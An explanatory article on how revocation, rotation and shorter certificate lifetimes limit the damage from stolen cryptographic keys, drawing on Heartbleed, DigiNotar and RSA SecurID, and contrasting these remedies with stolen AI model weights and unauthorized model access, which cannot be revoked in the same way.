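# Revocation and rotation after key theft, and why stolen model weights cannot be revoked

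## What does a thief gain from a stolen key, and what does a thief gain from stolen weights?

A cryptographic key is a number needed to perform an operation such as signing a message or decrypting a file, and anyone who has the key can perform that operation. Model weights are also numbers, often many billions of them, which are set during training and determine an AI model's output. A thief can copy either without removing the original, so the owner may not notice the theft. Most of the standard responses to key theft work by getting other people's computers to stop accepting the key.

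### Keys, signatures and certificates

Most keys that matter on the web come in pairs. The private key is a secret number that stays with its owner, and the public key is a related number that anyone may know. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that it is not feasible to compute the private key from the public one. A signature is a number computed from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, and changing even one character of the message makes the check fail. The verifier is the person, program or device that does this check and decides whether to accept the result.

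Some systems use one secret number, called a symmetric key, on both sides instead of a pair. The drawback is that anyone who can check a message can also forge one.

A shop at example.com keeps a private key on its server. When a customer's browser connects, the server signs data unique to that connection, and the browser checks the signature with the shop's public key. A correct signature proves that the machine at the other end has the private key, but not that the machine belongs to example.com, since anybody can generate a key pair and claim the name.

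A certificate fills that gap. It is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party, with a serial number and an expiry date. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation whose signature browsers and operating systems accept. To check that signature, the browser needs the authority's own public key, which comes in another certificate signed by someone else. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, studies how websites reacted to a 2014 software flaw that could expose their private keys. It illustrates the process with a chain of three certificates: one for example.com, one for the authority that signed it, and one for a root authority. The root signs its own certificate, which by itself proves nothing. The browser accepts it because the maker of the browser or operating system installed it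 in advance.

Chains are used because a verifier starts with a limited number of authority keys that it can be sure of and has to reach every other key from those, according to Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008) in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, the Internet standard for certificates. The certificates are public, and the shop's server sends its own to every visitor, so the only part of the arrangement worth stealing is a private key.

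### The acceptance rule

A verifier accepts a message if the signature checks out and the key is on its current list of trusted keys. Written out, for a message *m* with signature *s*, a public key *K* and a time *t*:

accept at time *t* if and only if Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*) = true and *K* ∈ *L*(*t*)

The first condition is arithmetic on the three numbers alone, so its result is the same on every machine and at any time. The second depends on *L*(*t*), the verifier's list, which can differ between browsers and change from day to day.

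A browser checks a website's key when it needs to, rather than storing a list of every site's key. It accepts example.com's key if the site's certificate leads up to an installed root, nothing in the chain has expired, and no authority has withdrawn any of it. Cooper and colleagues describe this last check as fetching a suitably recent list of withdrawn certificates and confirming that the certificate's serial number is absent. Zhang and colleagues call the system a "default-valid model", in which a certificate whose key may have been stolen stays valid until it expires or someone acts to withdraw it.

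A thief who copies the private key of example.com can build an imitation of the shop that presents the real certificate and signs with the real key, so customers' browsers give no warning. The thief still has to steer customers to the imitation, for instance by controlling the wireless network they are using, so the key is more useful to thieves who can do that.

A thief who copies an authority's private key gains far more, because that key can sign new certificates for any name, including example.com, whose own key never left its server. Barker and Barker write that the same key may also let the thief forge the authority's lists of withdrawn certificates.

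### Revocation, rotation and distrust

Revocation means telling verifiers to reject a key, certificate or token before it expires. A token is a device or piece of data that someone presents to prove they are allowed to log in. Revocation does not change the key itself. After example.com revokes its certificate, the thief's copy of the private key still produces correct signatures, and a browser that has not received the revocation will continue to accept them.

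So revocation depends on telling verifiers that a key is compromised. The shop reports the theft to its authority, which traditionally publishes it in a certificate revocation list, a dated and signed file of serial numbers that verifiers download. Authorities issue a new list at regular intervals, which Cooper and colleagues give as hourly, daily or weekly. A theft reported just after one list comes out may not reach verifiers until the next. An online service that answers queries about single certificates shortens the wait, but the verifier has to trust that service.

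The exposure window is the time during which a stolen key still works for the thief. It starts with the theft and ends when the certificate expires or when the verifiers the thief wants to fool have stopped accepting the key, whichever comes first. The owner discovers the theft sometime during this window, if at all. Browsers and site owners have a poor record of acting promptly.

Revoking the certificate leaves example.com without a working one, so the shop also needs rotation, which means replacing a key or secret with a new one and no longer accepting the old one. Its administrator generates a new key pair, sends the public key to the authority in a signing request, and installs the certificate that comes back. The key pair must be new because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, getting a new certificate for the old key does nothing about the theft. They also note that the web's protocols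 don't link revocation to replacement. A site can get its new certificate before, during or after revoking the old one, or never revoke the old one at all. In that last case the shop looks repaired to customers, but the thief can keep using the old certificate until it expires.

Rotating keys is also worthwhile when nobody suspects a theft. Barker and Barker consider an undetected compromise the worst kind, and replacing keys on a schedule at least limits how long one can last. They suggest using a private signing key for one to three years.

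Distrust means that the makers of browsers or operating systems remove a whole certificate authority from the list their software accepts. The decision is theirs because a root authority has nobody above it to revoke its certificate. If the root above example.com loses its private key, or browser makers lose confidence in how it is run, they may remove it. The shop's certificate then no longer leads to a root that browsers trust, and customers see a warning. The shop's own key is still secret and the signatures are still mathematically valid, but the shop needs a certificate from another authority before it can trade normally, as does every other site that depended on the same root.

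### Three uses of keys

Barker and Barker sort keys into 29 types by purpose. After a theft, it is more useful to sort them into fewer groups, by whose cooperation the thief needs to use the key.

A key that proves identity or permission, such as one behind a web certificate or a login token, works only if a verifier accepts it each time. An employee of example.com might sign in to the shop's stock system with a small device that contains a private key, or the system might issue a string of data after a password check and accept that string for the rest of the day. A thief with either token can act as that employee. The shop is itself the verifier and keeps the list, so the remedy is much simpler than it is for certificates. According to Barker and Barker, a symmetric key could in theory be revoked by deleting it from the server's storage, although organisations more often add it to a list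 of compromised keys to keep a record.

Key theft can also cast doubt on signatures made before the theft. If a customer received a signed invoice from example.com on day 1 and a thief took the key on day 15, the customer can reasonably keep trusting the invoice because it arrived before the theft. Someone who first sees the invoice on day 20 cannot, because the thief could have forged and backdated it. A timestamp from a trusted third party can show that the invoice was signed before the theft.

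Keys that decrypt data work differently because no verifier takes part in their use. Suppose example.com encrypts its nightly backups, which contain customers' addresses and orders. A thief who has copied both the backups and the key can read the backups on a private machine. Barker and Barker warn that disclosure of such a key exposes everything encrypted under it, past or future. Rotating the key protects later backups but not the copies already taken, unless the thief has the files and not yet the key. Partly for this reason, they advise using different keys for different purposes and limiting how much data any single key protects.

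The remaining use of a stolen key is to unlock devices or content. If the shop sells films for offline viewing, each customer's player contains a key that opens them, and someone who extracts that key can watch or share the films without paying. If the shop's warehouse has electronic locks, a copied key opens the doors. Whether the owner can stop a stolen key from working depends on where the key is checked and whether the owner can still change that check. The owner can send a networked lock a new list of which keys to accept, but a film already distributed and encrypted with the old key will open for anyone who has that key.

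### Model weights and what it takes to run them

RAND (2024), a study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft, defines weights as a model's learnable parameters. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers to bring the model's output closer to what its developers want. The finished weights determine how a language model predicts the next fragment of text from the text it receives, and the model writes an answer by repeating that step.

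Model weights are expensive to produce. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A private key is short enough to copy out by hand, whereas RAND expected the weights of leading models to take up terabytes and to keep growing. It counted this size in the defenders' favour, since such a large transfer is easier to spot or block.

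Weights are a file, and to run them a thief needs inference code, which is software that reads an input, carries out the multiplications in the right order and turns the result back into text. To write that code, the thief needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged and connected. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many engineers have to know. It also thought a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief also needs chips with enough combined memory to hold the file, and electricity to power and cool them.

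All of this costs far less than training. RAND estimated that running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The estimate is old now, but it still illustrates the difference in scale. A thief with the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model, which RAND believes the thief can do without restrictions or monitoring.

### Using a model without taking it

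Most people who use a leading AI model have no access to its weights. They send requests over the Internet to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and get text back. The server is a verifier: it checks a token with each request, and the developer controls the list of tokens it accepts. Someone who steals a customer's token can use the model at that customer's expense until the developer revokes the token. This is theft of a key, and however serious its consequences, it doesn't give the thief the weights.

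News reports sometimes blur the difference between stolen access and stolen weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and restricted it to about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private online forum began using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from its knowledge of the company's past practices, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (2026). The title uses the word "leaked", but the article describes people sending requests to a model on someone else's machines and mentions no copying of weights. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's systems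 and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

Anthropic could shut such users out by changing what its servers, or its vendor's, accept. But the group reportedly still had access when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April, about two days after Bloomberg's story. A developer has to identify illegitimate requests before it can refuse them, which is harder when they come through a partner's account. One security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had legitimate access.

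Unauthorised users can also gain something they keep after losing access. In distillation, a company collects many answers from someone else's model and trains its own model to imitate them. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, released an advisory accusing six Chinese AI companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies alleged millions of interactions with American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. Blocking the accounts stops the collection, but the company keeps the answers it has already gathered. Distillation produces a different model with its own weights, which may fall short of the original and which the imitator has to pay to train, whereas a thief who copies the weights gets the original model.

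## How well does revoking a certificate work?

Revoking a website's certificate takes several steps by different parties, and the stolen key keeps working as long as any step fails. Site owners have often not requested revocation, and most browsers have only partly checked for it. The industry increasingly relies on the simpler remedy of issuing certificates that expire sooner.

### The steps after a theft

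Suppose the administrator of example.com finds out that someone has copied the server's private key. The administrator first has to close the security hole that let the thief in, because otherwise the thief can copy the next key too. The administrator then rotates the key, putting a new key pair and certificate on every server that used the old ones, and asks the certificate authority to revoke the old certificate. After the authority publishes the revocation, each customer's browser still has to learn of it and refuse the old certificate.

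Certificate authorities must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of receiving evidence that someone has compromised its private key. This deadline comes from *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, a clause in the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers. Authorities must follow these rules if they want browsers to accept their certificates. The limit is five days for certain other faults. The 24-hour deadline doesn't limit how long a theft goes unnoticed or how long the owner waits before reporting it.

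Authorities don't always meet the deadline. In April 2020 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates and is now the largest authority, revoked a batch of certificates with compromised keys about half an hour late, according to *Let's Encrypt: Failure to revoke key-compromised certificates within 24 hours* (2020), a report on the public bug tracker of Mozilla, which makes Firefox. That delay did little harm. Longer delays tend to happen because customers aren't ready. During a mass revocation by DigiCert, another large authority, several of its major customers struggled to replace their certificates within 24 hours, according to a comment in Mozilla's *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322*. An authority in that position has to either miss the deadline or break its customers' websites. Wilson (2024), in *Revocation Timelines*, told the Forum of "numerous incidents" in which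 authorities had also overrun the five-day limit.

Many site owners never handle the key, because a hosting company generates it and obtains the certificate for them. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) points out that these owners generally have no direct way to revoke the certificate. They could prove to the certificate authority that they control the domain and ask it to revoke, but hosting platforms rarely build this option into their service.

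### Why browsers carry on without an answer

A browser that downloads an authority's revocation list can reuse it until the list expires, which saves bandwidth but can delay when the browser learns of new revocations. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an overview from the Asia-Pacific Internet address registry, shows a Let's Encrypt list issued on 22 April 2026 and usable until 1 May. A browser that saved this list could go nine days without learning of a later revocation.

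Revocation lists can also be very large, and a browser has to download the whole list to check one certificate. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, downloaded 2,800 lists daily for six months. Most were tiny, but those covered few certificates. The median certificate's list was 51 kilobytes. The largest list was 76 megabytes, which would take longer to download than most people would wait for a page to load.

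The Online Certificate Status Protocol, or OCSP, lets a browser check a single certificate instead. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the authority, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This uses much less data, but the page has to wait for the reply, and the authority learns which site the visitor is opening. The answer may also be out of date, since browsers can reuse a signed answer for days.

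A browser that asks a certificate authority whether a certificate has been revoked may get no answer, because the authority's server is down or a hotel's network blocks the query. If the browser then refuses to connect (hard-fail), a fault at one authority can make thousands of working websites unreachable. Most browsers therefore soft-fail, meaning that they open the page as if the certificate had not been revoked.

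Soft-fail doesn't protect users when revocation matters most. A thief who controls a café's wireless network to steer customers to the imitation shop can also block the browser's query to the authority. The browser gets no reply, accepts the revoked certificate and opens the page. Adam Langley, a Google engineer quoted by APNIC, concluded that online checking is useless because it doesn't stop attacks and only slows things down.

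Liu and colleagues disagreed with that conclusion and favoured hard-fail, which would warn users of a real risk and might lead customers to pressure authorities whose servers were unreliable. Browser makers replied that hard-fail would make those servers attractive targets, because anyone who knocked one offline would take down every site that depended on it. Liu and colleagues thought authorities could manage this by spreading copies of the signed answers across many servers, as large websites do with their own files. Browser makers mostly kept soft-fail, which is understandable, because a user who can open a page in one browser but not in another will blame the one that failed.

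A technique called stapling avoids the separate query. The website's server fetches a recent signed answer from the authority and sends it along with the certificate, which is fast and private. But a thief's server can leave the answer out, and a browser that soft-fails will still accept the certificate. A certificate can close this gap by including an instruction to reject it unless an answer is attached. Stapling was rare, however, when Liu and colleagues measured it in March 2015. They found that only about 3% of certificates were served entirely by servers that supported it, although they thought a single scan somewhat undercounted.

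### What site owners did after Heartbleed

All of this assumes that the owner asks for revocation. Researchers had a rare chance to test that assumption when a software flaw called Heartbleed meant that a large share of websites had to replace their keys in the same week.

The flaw was in OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypted connections. A browser could send a server a short test message and ask for it back, stating how long the message was. Faulty versions of OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send one character, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory. By repeating the request, the attacker might eventually collect the private key. OpenSSL kept no log of these messages. Cloudflare, which runs servers for many websites, set up a test site and invited people to attack it. Several obtained its key, according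 to Cloudflare's *Certificate Revocation and Heartbleed* (2014).

The flaw became public on 7 April 2014, giving every administrator of an affected server good reason to fix the software, replace the key and revoke the old certificate. Zhang and colleagues measured how many did. They used roughly weekly scans of the whole Internet from October 2013 to late April 2014, and kept the 628,692 valid certificates that belonged to the million most popular domains. To find the servers that had once been vulnerable, including those already repaired, they looked for servers that advertised the test-message feature. Repaired servers still advertised it, and almost no other software in use did. This method identified 98% of the servers on a list of those known to have been vulnerable.

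This left 107,712 certificates whose keys an attacker could have taken. Three weeks after the announcement, 73% of them had not been replaced and more than 87% had not been revoked. Owners of popular sites did better, but not by enough to change the overall result. These figures count exposed keys, and nobody knows how many were actually stolen. But owners could not rule out theft, so it was still sensible to replace and revoke the certificates.

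Owners who replaced certificates because of Heartbleed left 60% of the old ones unrevoked. A fifth of those would stay valid for two years or more, some until 2020. About 4% of the replacement certificates contained the same public key as before, which made the replacement pointless. Key reuse is common in ordinary times because administrators often send the certificate authority the same signing request as last time, which contains the old public key. At some points in the study, up to 53% of all new certificates reused the old key.

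Slow publishing by the authorities does not explain these results, because 95% of revocation lists were less than a day old when Zhang and colleagues downloaded them. The number of revocations fell every weekend, even in the weeks just after the announcement, which suggests that revocations had to wait for people at the websites, the authorities or both.

Cost may have held some of them back. Cloudflare replaced and revoked all the certificates it managed for customers. This added almost 134,000 entries to one list belonging to its authority, GlobalSign, according to Netcraft's *Chrome users oblivious to Heartbleed revocation tsunami* (2014). Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014) reports that the list grew from about 22 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes, and that browsers downloading it created some 40 gigabits per second of new traffic. At an assumed price of $10 a month for each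 megabit per second, that traffic would have cost $400,000 a month. Cloudflare carried much of the load itself and didn't charge GlobalSign for it. Still, the estimate shows an awkward incentive, since an authority has to pay more when its customers act responsibly and revoke their certificates.

### What browsers check

Liu and colleagues followed up with scans running to March 2015, covering about five million certificates. By then owners had revoked more than 8% of all unexpired certificates, up from just over 1% before Heartbleed, which caused most of the increase. The 8% includes certificates that websites had stopped using, although the paper's summary describes them as "served". Among certificates still in use, fewer than 1% were revoked. In these unusual cases, the owner had revoked the certificate but left it in use on at least one machine.

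The team also built 244 test websites with different arrangements of revoked certificates and missing responses to revocation checks, and visited them with 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser handled every case correctly with its default settings, though Internet Explorer came closest. None of the browsers tested on phones checked for revocation, probably to save data and battery. According to Liu and colleagues, administrators saw little reason to revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and the resulting lack of revocations gave browser makers little reason to add checks.

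Google stopped having its Chrome browser ask authorities about most certificates. Instead, it collects the authorities' lists of revoked certificates, picks out some of the entries, and sends them to every copy of Chrome in a list called a CRLSet. Chrome checks this list on the user's own machine, where a thief on the network can't block the check. But Google capped the file at 250 kilobytes, and Liu and colleagues found only 0.35% of all revocations in it. The share was higher for the thousand most popular domains, at 41 of 392 revocations.

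These measurements are more than ten years old, and browsers have since diverged. Chrome still works in much the same way. *CRLSets*, a document from the open-source Chromium project on which Chrome is based, describes Chrome's list of revoked certificates mainly as a way to block certificates in an emergency. The list includes only some other revocations, and Chrome generally does not check certificates online. Microsoft's Edge, built on the same code, also uses the list, according to *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022).

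Firefox now stores all revocations, which had been impractical because of their size. The roughly three thousand active revocation lists total 300 megabytes, as Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) explains, while Firefox's new system needs about 300 kilobytes a day. It uses filters, which are compact tables for checking whether an item belongs to a set. A small filter flags every revoked certificate but also some good ones by mistake. Authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, so Mozilla can find those mistakes in advance and send a second filter that corrects them. Firefox updates the data every 12 hours. The system has been on for all desktop users since version 137, and Mozilla has since prepared it for Android.

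According to Mozilla, Chrome's current list covers about 1% of revocations, or 35,000 of four million. A stolen key's chance of reaching the list may be higher than 1%, because most revocations may be routine, such as when a company closes a site, and Google tries to select the ones that matter. But the selection relies partly on the reasons that authorities record, and Mozilla notes that about half of all revocations have no recorded reason and many of the rest have an ambiguous one. Zhang and colleagues found that "key compromise" was the recorded reason for barely 1% of the revocations prompted by Heartbleed. The owner of a small shop can therefore expect Firefox to block a stolen key within a day of revocation, but has no such assurance about Chrome, which has far more users.

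Online checks are disappearing. The CA/Browser Forum voted in August 2023 to make them optional for certificate authorities and to make revocation lists compulsory, according to Feisty Duck's *The slow death of OCSP*. Let's Encrypt switched off its service, which had answered about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year, on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave privacy as the main reason. Even if Let's Encrypt kept no records of who visited which site, a court could have ordered it to start. APNIC lists Safari among the browsers that make online checks, but Let's Encrypt's certificates no longer include an address where browsers can send them.

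### The exposure window

A formula shows what determines the length of the exposure window. Let *L* be the time left until the certificate expires, counted from the moment of theft. Let *D* be the time until the owner detects the theft, *R* the further time until the authority revokes the certificate, and *P* the time the news takes to reach the browser that the thief wants to fool. Then the window *W* is

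*W* = min(*L*, *D* + *R* + *P*)

Suppose a thief steals the key of example.com when the site's certificate has 100 days left. The shop notices the theft after 20 days, and the authority revokes the certificate one day later. A customer's copy of Firefox receives the revocation within half a day, so the window for that customer is at most 21.5 days. If Chrome's list never includes the certificate, *P* has no limit, and the window for a customer using Chrome is the full 100 days.

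The 24-hour rule limits only part of *R*, and better lists reduce only *P*. Neither helps if the owner never notices the theft, a serious possibility with a flaw like Heartbleed that leaves no trace. *D* then has no limit, and the window ends only when the certificate expires.

Expiry also works without anyone sending a message, because the browser compares the date in the certificate with its own clock. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) made this argument, calling reliance on revocation alone "untenable" and the enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable". Apple proposed the ballot. Among certificate authorities, 25 voted for it, none voted against, and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) were in favour.

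The first version of the Forum's rules let certificates last 60 months, and by 2025 the limit had fallen to 398 days. According to DigiCert, the ballot lowers it in three steps, to 200 days for certificates issued from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirmed in July that the first step is in force.

If nobody revokes the certificate and the theft is equally likely at any moment of its lifetime, the exposure window averages half that lifetime. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate and 23.5 days for a 47-day one.

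Suppose revocation always takes effect *S* days after the theft, where *S* is *D* + *R* + *P*, and the certificate lasts *T* days. If *S* is no longer than *T*, the theft falls within the last *S* days of the certificate's life with probability *S*/*T*. The certificate then expires before revocation takes effect, and the average window is *S*/2. If the theft happens earlier, the window is *S*. The overall average is therefore *S* − *S*²/(2*T*). If *S* is longer than *T*, the certificate always expires first and the average is *T*/2. The table shows the results in days.

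| Certificate lifetime | No revocation | Revocation effective after 30 days | Revocation effective after 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 199 | 28.9 | 5.0 |
| 200 days | 100 | 27.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 days | 50 | 25.5 | 4.9 |
| 47 days | 23.5 | 20.4 | 4.7 |
| 160 hours | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Cutting a certificate's lifetime from 398 to 47 days shortens the average window for misusing a stolen key by only about six hours if revocation works within five days, but by more than 175 days if revocation doesn't work at all. Shorter lifetimes therefore mainly substitute for revocation, and most of the benefit goes to users whose browsers would not have learned that the certificate was revoked.

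APNIC doubts that the change achieves much. Attackers now complete a break-in within minutes or hours, so it considers a limit of 45 days little better than one of 90. The objection is fair when a thief needs only an afternoon to collect passwords through a fake online shop, which none of the planned steps would prevent. It is weaker when the attacker wants to read a company's traffic quietly for months. Shorter limits also help indirectly, because administrators who have to renew every few weeks will want software to do it, and the same software can replace a certificate quickly after a theft.

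Some certificates already expire soon enough to meet APNIC's objection at least partly. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made certificates lasting 160 hours available to everyone (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). The Forum's rules do not require certificates this short-lived to be revoked, which is reasonable because a browser could hold an outdated revocation list for longer than the certificate lasts. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, because many of its users have not fully automated renewal and a missed renewal would soon take their site down. It is shortening its ordinary certificates from 90 days to 45.

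The averages in the table hold only if the site uses a new key at each renewal, which short lifetimes do not guarantee. Langley, who proposed certificates lasting a few days long before they were available, noted that the private key could stay the same while only the certificate changed. This is convenient for the server, but it also lets an unnoticed thief keep using the stolen key, because the shop sends its newest certificate to every visitor and the thief can collect it after each renewal. APNIC also warns that a thief able to impersonate the shop may persuade an authority to issue a certificate for the thief's own key. The shop then has to discover that certificate and convince the authority to revoke it too.

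## What does it cost to replace an authority, a master key or millions of tokens?

A shop that loses one private key has to replace one certificate. Recovery is a much bigger job when millions of people's connections or logins depend on a single company or key. In four such cases between 2011 and 2026, blocking a key or certificate that the owner knew to be bad was usually quick. It took far longer to work out what else the thief could use and to get working replacements to everyone who had relied on the old keys.

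### DigiNotar: certificates missing from the records

In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and from 10 July used its servers to issue false certificates. In August an attacker used one of these certificates to intercept the Google traffic of people in Iran. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, traces the break-in and the response.

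DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs what it receives without releasing the key. The intruder controlled all eight of the servers that managed DigiNotar's certificates, and so had no need to copy a key. The module used a key only after someone had activated it with a smartcard, but DigiNotar had no general record of these activations. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that some servers had gone on producing revocation lists automatically. Those lists must be signed, so their keys must have been active, and the intruder could have used them too. DigiNotar ran several authorities with separate keys. It could offer reassurance about only one, which issued certificates for card payments in shops, because that authority's smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

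DigiNotar first tried to revoke the false certificates one by one. On 19 July its staff repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with the company's administrative records, and found that the two didn't match. According to Fox-IT's interim report, the company revoked the false certificates it could identify, then another 75 on 27 July and one for google.com on 29 July. By the end of July it believed it had contained the problem. It did not promptly tell its customers or the government. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists that failure first among the issues it identifies.

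On 28 August a customer of an Iranian internet provider posted a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, and it had caught another false google.com certificate, which DigiNotar had not revoked. DigiNotar revoked it the next day, by which time the attacker had been using it for weeks.

DigiNotar had missed this certificate because its serial number was not in the system's records, and an authority can't revoke a certificate it doesn't know exists. Fox-IT concluded that nobody could say how many more there were. The final report identified 531 false certificates but described the list as incomplete. The intruder controlled the servers that held the log files and had deleted or altered some database records. A suspicious log entry might therefore reveal a false certificate, but the absence of such entries didn't show that there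 were no others.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought DigiNotar's software might have let the intruder issue a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, differing only in its public key. DigiNotar could not have revoked such a copy by serial number without also revoking the customer's real certificate.

On 1 September DigiNotar reversed the rule on the server that browsers used to check individual certificates. As the SANS Internet Storm Center explained, such a server normally answers "good" for every serial number that is not on its list of revoked certificates. DigiNotar's server now answered "good" only for serial numbers the company knew to be genuine and "revoked" for all others, including those of false certificates that nobody had found yet.

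The new rule still worked only if browsers sent a query, and because of soft-fail, an attacker could fool most of them by blocking it. Some old browsers, such as Internet Explorer 6, never sent one. A false certificate that reused a genuine serial number would also have passed. The attacker in Iran evidently let many queries through, because Hoogstraaten and colleagues used them to estimate the number of victims. They counted 298,140 Internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

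The remaining option was to distrust the whole company. On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still had the company on their lists then removed it. Hoogstraaten and colleagues considered this unavoidable because nobody could rule out further false certificates. In that situation, the standards for certificate authorities required DigiNotar to revoke every certificate the affected authorities had issued, and software makers to remove those authorities from their lists.

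This was hard on customers whose certificates were genuine. They included ministries, lawyers, notaries and court officers, and some used the certificates to make electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. DigiNotar also issued certificates under the government's own scheme, PKIoverheid. On the day the government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, the company's board appointed an operational director to act on behalf of the Dutch state. This gave the government control of the company, which made sense because somebody had to keep the systems running while customers moved elsewhere.

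The move took about two months. The Dutch telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of legally binding signatures on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. All its government certificates and legally binding signature certificates were revoked on 28 September, 25 days after the government had withdrawn its trust. Most of the remaining public certificates were revoked on 1 November. Even then, certificates stayed valid for the Dutch tax administration, which added other security measures and accepted what it considered a minimal remaining risk.

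The total cost is not known. DigiNotar's owners and creditors lost the business, the state took over running it, and each customer had to get and install certificates from another authority. A new certificate for a Dutch ministry did not help the people in Iran whose passwords or messages the attacker had captured, though they could change their passwords.

### RSA: a secret inside 40 million devices

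In March 2011, the security company RSA disclosed that attackers had broken into its systems and taken information about SecurID, its login device. The attackers stole the secret keys that the devices use to generate login codes, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of US officials and industry experts that examined major cyberattacks.

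Each SecurID token contains a secret number, called a seed, and a clock. The employer's login server has a copy of the seed and its own clock. At any moment both can compute

code = *F*(seed, time)

where *F* scrambles the two inputs so that someone who sees a few codes can't work out the seed or the next code. The time input advances in fixed steps, typically of a minute, and the token shows a new code at each step. An employee types in the current code, usually with a PIN or password, and the server checks that it matches its own result.

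The seed is a symmetric key, so anyone who has it can produce every future code. Once a thief had taken the seeds from RSA, it no longer helped for employees to guard their tokens or for employers to guard their servers. The thief still had to learn which seed belonged to which employee and get that person's PIN or password. But tokens exist to protect accounts whose passwords have leaked, and a stolen seed removes that protection.

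An employer could revoke a stolen seed in moments by deleting it from the login server, but the employee then could not log in without a new token, because the seed was built into the old one. RSA had to make and deliver each replacement, and the employer had to register it and hand it out. CNNMoney put the number of affected tokens at more than 40 million and cited an estimate that nearly 80% of banks used them.

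RSA disclosed the attack on 17 March but did not immediately offer to replace every customer's tokens. It published advice and contacted thousands of customers to help them follow it, as it later told Congress. In May, reports linked cloned SecurID tokens to an attack on Lockheed Martin, an American defence contractor (Softpedia, 2011). By 7 June, 82 days after the disclosure, RSA was offering replacement tokens to any customer who asked, including those it did not consider at risk, or extra login monitoring as an alternative (Ullrich, 2011, *RSA Offers to Replace Tokens*).

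RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, argued that the Lockheed Martin attack revealed no new weakness in the tokens. Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends 66 million to clean up RSA SecureID* quotes him calling the attack the only confirmed use of the stolen information and treating it as evidence that the thieves wanted defence secrets. A bank could reasonably have concluded that it was not a target. If replacement was sensible for defence contractors after the attack, however, it had been sensible before, because the thieves had the same information in March as in June. EMC attributed the wider offer to "heightened customer concerns" following press coverage.

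The reported cost of $66 million was only part of the total. EMC recorded a charge of $66.3 million in the second quarter of 2011 for expanding its help to customers, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2011), a quarterly report to the US financial regulator. A charge of this kind includes costs that a company expects but has not yet paid, though some news stories described it as money already spent. EMC expected the work to continue until about the end of the year. It had also recorded costs in the first quarter for investigating the attack, strengthening its systems and assisting customers. At the end of June it still had $81.3 million set aside.

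EMC did not need all of that money. In October 2012 it said in another regulatory filing (*Form 8-K*, 2012) that releasing the excess would add about $18 million to its net income for the year.

The charge was about a third of RSA's revenue for the quarter, which was $196 million. Without it, RSA's gross profit would have been about 68% of revenue instead of 35%. For EMC as a whole, the charge was only 1.4% of revenue, and quarterly profit still rose from a year earlier. An independent company of RSA's size would have found the same bill much harder to pay.

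The $81.3 million reserve comes to about $2 for each of the 40 million tokens, and it had to cover monitoring as well. That seems too little to make and deliver a new device for every user, so EMC probably expected many customers to keep their old tokens. Softpedia reported that at the end of July it was still unclear how many had asked for new ones. EMC's figures leave out the time that customers' staff spent registering and distributing tokens.

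### Microsoft: a key that should have retired

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, and in more than 500 personal accounts. The group, which Microsoft called Storm-0558, signed login tokens with a private key it had obtained. Microsoft had created the key in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that industry researchers link the same group to the RSA theft.

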